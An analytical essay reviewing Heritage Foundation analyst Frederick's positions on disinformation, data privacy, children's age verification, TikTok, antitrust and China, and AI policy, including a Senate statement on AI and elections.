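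The best defense of her consistency is that her earlier proposals had a different target, foreign governments. In her written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record* (Frederick, 2019), she approved of companies removing "malign, foreign, state-supported influence campaigns of verified disinformation". A person can reasonably want Facebook to remove Russian intelligence operations and leave American voters alone.

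But that distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Foreign campaigns often imitate Americans or repeat what Americans already say, so a bank of suspicious phrases would flag Americans' posts too. Frederick noted in 2018 that disinformation exploits an "ideologically divided public" and targets a wider audience than most terrorist propaganda. The joint teams would also have created the kind of regular contact between officials and platforms that she condemned in 2022 as a "growing symbiosis".

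Her view of American institutions changed more clearly. In CNAS's *The Razor's Edge* (2020), she described how surveillance was spreading in democracies in the name of public safety. The United States had one camera for every 4.6 people, almost as many as China's one for every 4.1, and the FBI had searched driver's license photos for more than a decade. She still thought that courts, a free press and engaged citizens would keep surveillance in check. In the Road Map, she listed nearly the same safeguards but called them "increasingly in jeopardy", because the government could now draw on companies "eager to target their own countrymen".

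That is the closest Frederick came to explaining the change, and it is a judgment about politics between September 2020 and February 2022, not about the technology. Cato found the history surprising because the American government had used technology to restrict liberties long before Big Tech existed. Frederick does not seem to have directly addressed her earlier proposals on disinformation.

Around late 2023, while she directed Heritage's center, Frederick wrote a statement in a personal capacity to Senate leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators. She recommended AI tools to "detect, analyze, and disrupt disinformation", and did not limit the recommendation to foreign sources. This is hard to reconcile with the Road Map, where she treated rules against "misinformation" as a form of viewpoint discrimination.

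### Privacy law

Her proposals on data privacy changed much less. In November 2019, she testified to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Terrorism, at a hearing that Senator Josh Hawley chaired. Frederick (2019), in *How Corporations and Big Tech Leave Our Data Exposed to Criminals*, asked Congress to limit how long companies and agencies keep personal data. She also asked it to classify biometric data, such as face scans, which can't be replaced like a stolen password, as "sensitive", with extra protection.

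A year later, in *Democracy by Design*, Frederick (2020) called for a federal framework covering both government and business, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission. Companies would need consent before collecting biometric data. She presented privacy as the center of a democratic alternative to China. Her work did not always treat reuse as a threat. In *Democracy's Digital Defenses*, Frederick and Fontaine (2021) welcomed privacy tools that people were "repurposing" against authoritarian governments.

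The Road Map copies the sentence proposing the federal framework almost word for word. It adds a rule that people must opt in before a company shares their data with any third party, and a right to sue companies that break it. Successful plaintiffs would receive a minimum payment and could recover legal fees. These provisions make the right more useful, because few people can prove what the misuse of their data cost them and few lawyers would take a case worth $50. However, the Supreme Court held in 2021 that people can seek damages in federal court only if a violation caused them concrete harm.

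In 2020, Frederick wanted federal privacy law to override state laws and end a "patchwork" of obligations. The Road Map's recommendations do not repeat this proposal, and they encourage states to act against Big Tech themselves. In April 2024, Frederick testified to a House subcommittee that was considering bills on privacy and children's safety. One draft, the American Privacy Rights Act, would have overridden most state privacy laws and let individuals sue, but Congress did not pass it.

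### Children and age checks

Frederick's case for protecting children relied heavily on Facebook's internal research, in which 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Among teenage users who reported suicidal thoughts, 6% traced them to Instagram. Because these figures reflect what teenagers believed about the cause, they are a good reason to investigate but do not establish how much harm the app did. Frederick also pointed out that YouTube had easily paid a $170 million penalty in 2019 for collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' permission.

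The research became public through Frances Haugen, a former Facebook manager. Frederick used the research but accused Haugen of exploiting teenagers' health to demand more policing of speech, and warned that the left would "not stop with child safety".

Her own remedies were modest at first. The Road Map asks companies to enforce their existing age limits "aggressively" and to strengthen parental controls for users under 18. It says Congress should require the controls if companies have not made significant commitments within three years. The Heritage Foundation's page on Frederick lists five short pieces about children between June 2022 and September 2024. One of them, from August 2024, about six months before the three years were up, is titled "Government Can Help Parents Against Big Tech".

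Enforcing an age limit is hard to reconcile with Frederick's views on surveillance. A website cannot identify children without also checking adults, usually through an identity document, a face scan or an outside data source. Civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, object that this discourages adults from reading lawful material, ends anonymity for some of them and creates records that thieves or officials could obtain. An age check is also a good example of the mechanism Frederick describes, in which a tool with a narrow and popular purpose could later be used to control access to other things.

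Her privacy proposals would partly address the risks of age checks. A ban on indefinite data storage and strict limits on biometric data would leave less to steal or reuse, especially if a site learned only that a visitor was over 18. Those protections would need to take effect before the checks or alongside them. Frederick was confident that a law could survive a constitutional challenge, judging by the title of her Daily Signal article, "A Way to Protect Kids Online That Passes Constitutional Muster".

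The Supreme Court has since supported that confidence in the case of pornography sites. In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton, decided 6–3 in June 2025, it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that states may keep such material from children and that the burden on adults was incidental, so it applied a less demanding test than courts normally use for laws that restrict speech by its content. The decision does not settle the question for social media, where children may lawfully read most posts.

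States have also tried to move age checks to the app store. In 2025, Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed laws that require stores to verify users' ages and obtain a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. A federal judge blocked the Texas law that December, shortly before it was due to take effect, and compared it to making every bookstore check the age of every customer at the door. Checking once at the store would spare people from showing identification to dozens of apps. It would also give Apple and Google, which Frederick had criticized for removing Parler, more personal data and more control over who can download what.

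## China and artificial intelligence

Frederick's two main subjects at Heritage, Big Tech and China, were hard to combine because weakening the largest American technology companies looks unwise if the United States is in a technology race with China. Ellis and Frederick (2022) tried to answer that objection in *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring*.

### The national security defense of Big Tech

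Dozens of former national security officials had warned that antitrust reform would hold back America's "national champions," let Chinese companies dominate, and expose Americans to hackers and foreign misinformation. Michael Ellis and Frederick called this a lobbying campaign and cited Politico's finding that all 12 signers of one September 2021 letter had ties to the tech industry. Those ties are a reason for caution, but they do not make the letter wrong. Ellis also had an interest, which the report disclosed in its closing note. He was general counsel of Rumble, a video company then suing Google under antitrust law.

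The dispute concerned two Senate bills. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped the largest platforms from favoring their own products, as the Road Map also proposed. The Open App Markets Act would have made Apple allow rival app stores and "side-loading" (installing an app without a store). Both bills had bipartisan support in the Judiciary Committee, but the full Senate voted on neither before that Congress ended.

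Ellis and Frederick replied first that American companies are not national champions in the Chinese sense. Alibaba and Huawei take direction from the CCP and receive subsidies and cheap capital in return. Washington has no such control over Google, which in 2018 refused to continue its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program.

They also argued that the companies depend on China. Apple assembled nearly all its iPhones there and earned almost a fifth of its revenue from Chinese customers. In 2017, it agreed to move Chinese users' iCloud data and the encryption keys to servers in China, where a state-owned company controls the data. The argument applies well to Apple but poorly to Facebook, which China blocks.

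Ellis and Frederick's last point was that competition produces more innovation than monopoly. They relied on a 1962 argument by the economist Kenneth Arrow. A monopolist earning, say, $10 million a year from a product would gain only $2 million a year by inventing a replacement that earned $12 million, while a newcomer who took the market with it would gain the full $12 million. They cited AT&T, which suppressed an early answering machine for more than 20 years because it feared that people would make fewer calls.

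But AT&T's laboratory also invented the transistor, and Arrow's calculation changes if a rival is about to invent the replacement anyway. The monopolist then stands to lose its $10 million, and Chinese companies may be such rivals. Events since 2022 support both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic, two young companies, moved to the front of AI research, but with money and computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

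Ellis and Frederick were most convincing on security. Both bills let a platform impose any protection that applied equally to its own products and its competitors'. The first bill also excluded companies under Chinese government control. Apple said side-loading would endanger iPhone users, but it had long allowed side-loading on Macs.

William Reinsch, a trade specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made the opposing case in CSIS's *The Wrath of Khan*. Reinsch accepted that new companies might eventually innovate better but argued that the United States could not wait for them while China took market share. He said that breaking up Standard Oil had created several American competitors, whereas restricting a technology company such as Apple today would mostly help Chinese competitors such as Huawei.

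The point about time is good, and Ellis and Frederick had no real answer to it. But Reinsch's examples are breakups, and the two bills would not have broken up any companies. It is hard to see how a second app store on American iPhones would help Huawei, which sells almost no phones in the United States.

Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor who had advised Senator Elizabeth Warren, made much the same argument from the left more than two years before Ellis and Frederick. In *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech*, Sitaraman (2020) called the security case against antitrust "backwards", arguing that the companies were entangled with China and that competition would bring more innovation. He went further on remedies, proposing breakups, rules borrowed from public utilities and more public funding for research.

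Sitaraman also raised a difficulty that Ellis and Frederick did not address. A monopoly with large profits might be able to do without China, while small companies with thin margins might need its factories and customers even more. Sitaraman answered that the largest companies were eager to expand there, which is true but does not show what smaller companies would do. A new phone maker would have the same reasons as Apple to assemble its phones in China. Ellis and Frederick's other proposals, including a ban on joint ventures with Chinese state-owned entities and wider limits on American investment in China, would have dealt with dependence on China more directly than either bill.

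### The case against TikTok

Five months later, in *TikTok Generation*, Frederick (2023) argued that a complete ban on the app was "the only viable option". Her main concerns were China's access to Americans' data and its influence over what they watch.

Frederick began her argument about data with China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires every organization and citizen to cooperate with state intelligence work. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is based in Beijing, and since April 2021 the Chinese government has held 1% of its main domestic subsidiary and a seat on that subsidiary's board. Leaked recordings of internal meetings showed that engineers in China had repeatedly looked at Americans' private data. In 2022, ByteDance admitted that it had used TikTok to track the locations of at least two American journalists, probably to find out who was leaking to the press. The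 tracking is her best evidence, because the company admitted it and the misuse was deliberate.

Her technical comparison is weaker. It uses a cybersecurity company's risk score for TikTok of 63.1 out of 100, the worst of more than 20 apps, against an average of 28.8. The score partly reflects trackers and weak code, which are reasons to distrust an app but don't show whether Chinese officials see its data.

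Frederick also worried about what combined datasets could reveal. Hackers linked to China had taken records from the US government's personnel office, a health insurer and the Marriott hotel chain. A person's TikTok location history may be of little use alone, but anyone who matched it to a stolen list of federal employees could learn where an official lives and travels.

On influence, Frederick cited leaked documents showing that TikTok had censored videos about Tiananmen Square and Tibetan independence. TikTok confirmed that the Chinese government had asked it to set up a covert propaganda account, though this does not prove that it complied. Frederick had no direct evidence that Beijing had steered the recommendations shown to Americans, but wrote that it would be "naive" to think Beijing had not used its powers.

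In a 2024 government court filing, a senior intelligence official wrote that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content outside China in response to Chinese demands (The Washington Times, 2024).

The day after its release, Frederick's report went into the record of a House hearing on TikTok. The record (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023) also contains an article in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the government had not justified a ban.

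### What she asked for and what happened

President Trump had tried to ban TikTok in 2020 under a law that lets presidents impose economic sanctions in an emergency. A judge blocked the ban, partly because the law exempts "informational materials" such as films and photographs. Frederick wanted Congress to limit that exemption to material reasonably free of links to hostile states. Her wording could also have let presidents restrict a film from a Chinese state studio, even though such a film has little to do with collecting data.

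Frederick proposed a framework for judging the risk of future apps by their audience, security, data collection and home country, with set responses such as a foreign investment review or sanctions. She called it "country-neutral", although an app from Iran, North Korea or Russia would trigger action because of where it came from.

She also asked Apple and Google to remove TikTok from their stores while Congress deliberated. A year earlier, she had condemned both companies for removing Parler. TikTok differs in being under foreign control, but both cases depend on Apple and Google's power to decide what Americans can install. The Open App Markets Act would have weakened that power, and side-loading would have let people install TikTok even if the stores removed it.

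In April 2024, President Biden signed Congress's softer alternative to a ban, a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. Frederick seems to have accepted this compromise, since a Heritage statement quoting her that March was titled "TikTok has a clear choice", according to the National Security Institute. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump repeatedly delayed its enforcement.

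In December 2025, TikTok signed a deal to form an American joint venture with investors including the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX, NewsRadio 910 WLTP reported in *TikTok Signs Deal To Launch New US Joint Venture* (2025). The new owners took control in January 2026. The Justice Department decided in July that TikTok was no longer a national security threat, and on August 11 the White House lifted its ban on the app on government devices, according to China Money Network's *TikTok Ban Lifted on US Government Devices Amid Ownership Shift* (2026).

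ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the 20% at which the 2024 law treats an app as foreign-controlled. An article on Techdirt's *bytedance* page pointed out that Americans still used the same app and that a separate law against TikTok on government devices remained in force. Frederick's report helped make the case for action, but the result fell short of what she wanted, because in 2023 she treated any significant link to ByteDance as a danger, and the company is still a large shareholder. She was working on national security in the White House throughout this period, but no public record shows what part she played.

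### Refusing to write AI rules with Beijing

Frederick and Denton (2023) objected to President Biden's promise to work with "our competitors" on AI, arguing in *The U.S., Not China, Should Take the Lead on AI* that this would let the CCP write the rules. They argued that cooperation requires agreement on what the technology is for, and that China wants it for control. As evidence, they cited Chinese surveillance exports to 96 countries, including a network of more than 4,000 cameras that Huawei helped build in Ecuador. Cooperation could also strengthen China's army, because official Chinese policy directs civilian technology toward military use.

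Frederick and Denton's evidence about surveillance is solid, but they treated joint research and agreements on limits as the same kind of cooperation. Joint research could give Chinese engineers useful knowledge, while an agreement on limits need not. Such an agreement also doesn't require shared values, as American and Soviet arms treaties showed. Within weeks of the article, the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Frederick and Denton could have argued that China might cheat, since a computer program is easier to hide than a missile, but they did not.

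They wanted the United States to be more active in the bodies that set international technical standards. China belongs to those bodies too, so this means negotiating with Beijing from a stronger position. They also asked American companies to release parts of their AI openly and asked Congress to promote "explainable AI", which lets users find out how a system reached its result.

In 2024, Frederick again argued, in Blaze Media's *Can we win the tech cold war with China?*, that if America and its allies solved the problem of privacy, they could design the products that "the rest of the world wants to use". At a conservative conference that July, she proposed a digital bill of rights to protect people's freedom to "compute as they see fit" and called for American models as a "bulwark" against Chinese ones, as Pero (2024) reported in *Some ‘Affirmative’ Conservative Solutions to Big Tech Dangers*.

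### The Senate statement on elections

Frederick wrote her statement to Schumer for a private Senate forum on AI and elections, the fifth in a series, held on November 8, 2023. Schumer described the participants as "balanced and bipartisan" in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023). Miller listed 18 of them, including executives from Facebook, Google and Microsoft, in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023). Sitaraman took part in another forum the same day.

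Frederick warned of fake audio and video, automated phishing emails tailored to individuals, detailed voter profiles, and propaganda aimed at small groups. She also worried about attackers who combine AI with hacking. In 2020, hackers took over a Kuwaiti state news account and falsely reported that American troops were leaving. Frederick asked the senators to imagine an official US account spreading AI-made pictures of a terrorist attack just before an election.

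Frederick recommended labels and watermarks on campaign material, AI systems that outsiders can audit, open release of some foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build), privacy by design, and AI tools against disinformation. Open release conflicts with watermarking because anyone who runs an open model can remove the code that adds the watermark. Labels would therefore mostly appear on material from people willing to disclose their use of AI. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute said a broad rule might also require a warning label on a political video because software had written its captions.

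The privacy advice has a technical mistake. Frederick described differential privacy as withholding some identifying information while sharing other data. In fact, it adds random noise to results so that nobody can learn much about any one person. Formally, a procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record and any set of results *S*,

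Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

Under differential privacy with ε set to 0.1, including one person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. This limit is important to Frederick's argument because someone with another dataset can often identify people in records without names, which is the danger she described in the TikTok report.

Much of the statement came from earlier work. Frederick acknowledged in her footnotes that she took "whole portions" of it from CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018), which she had co-written, from "Democracy by Design" (2020), and from the article with Denton. Her warning about fake video therefore predated ChatGPT by more than four years, which is to her credit. But the statement contains little about the chatbots that prompted the forum.

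The reuse also helps explain why her call for tools against disinformation fits poorly with the Road Map. In a footnote, she traces the call to the 2018 report, from before she joined Heritage. She suggested training machines to find "nefarious content" by analyzing the meaning of text, which would require somebody to decide which meanings are nefarious. She could have limited the call to finding fake accounts or AI-made images, which a company can do without judging anyone's opinion.

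### Loss of control

Frederick seems to have written little or nothing about AI escaping human control or causing a catastrophe by accident. In her article with Denton and her Senate statement, the danger comes from people who misuse AI, chiefly governments and propagandists. She said "we can bend the machines to our will" at the July 2024 conference.

Politico interviewed her that September and quoted her on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, in its year-end newsletter, reposted as *the year in 5 questions* (2024). She said that when she began working on AI policy in 2018, AGI was something "people whispered about in dark rooms". It "absolutely surprised" her that industry leaders now thought it was close. She did not say in the quoted passage whether AGI would be dangerous.

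Omitting the risk that AI might escape its makers' control makes it easier to refuse any deal with Beijing. If AI is only a weapon or a tool of control, the priority is having the better version. But that risk would endanger both China and the United States, which could give them reason to agree on limits even as enemies.

### How the forecasts held up

Frederick was right that AI would enter American campaigns, though this was already happening when she wrote. Miller reported that Schumer told the forum that political ads that year had used AI-made images and voices to show candidates in a bad light. On the same day, Meta said it would require a disclosure on political ads made or altered with AI, which is close to the labels Frederick wanted. In October 2025, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee released an AI-made video of Schumer.

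These examples don't show that AI-made ads changed many votes. They also come from American politics, while Frederick's closing argument to the senators was about competition with undemocratic governments.

Frederick wanted American companies to release open models before China "ships and standardizes its own offerings". Events have supported her warning but not her plan. By December 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese, although they were some months behind the best closed American ones. Open release also helps rivals. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military chatbot on a model released by Meta. But openness limits Beijing's influence too, because users can retrain Chinese models, as the American company Perplexity did in 2025 to remove censorship from a DeepSeek model.

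### China and state AI laws

By late 2025, technology companies were citing competition with China to argue against state AI laws. The Senate had voted 99–1 that summer against a ban on state AI regulation, but supporters of the ban tried again in the fall. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Five days later, Heritage published Dorsey's argument that Congress should pass federal standards before it overrides state ones.

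Ellis and Frederick had made much the same argument in 2022. Both times, Heritage's writers rejected the idea that large companies need freedom from new laws to beat China. Dorsey's sequence also matches Frederick's 2020 proposal that a federal privacy law replace state ones. Heritage therefore kept her position on China for at least eleven months after she left, even as the White House she had joined moved toward the opposite view.

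Dorsey's reasoning was new, however, because it relied on public trust, whereas Ellis and Frederick had relied on competition to produce better technology. Dorsey cited a survey in which 81% of people said they would be more willing to trust AI if laws governed its use. Such answers are weak evidence of behavior, since people often use services they say they distrust.

The Heritage Foundation's position had shifted by June 2026, when Bret Swanson and Jay Richards wrote in its new agenda that a patchwork of state laws "would grind America's competitive edge to a halt". They opposed a pause in AI development because of rivals such as China and warned conservatives against "screeds against 'Big Tech'".
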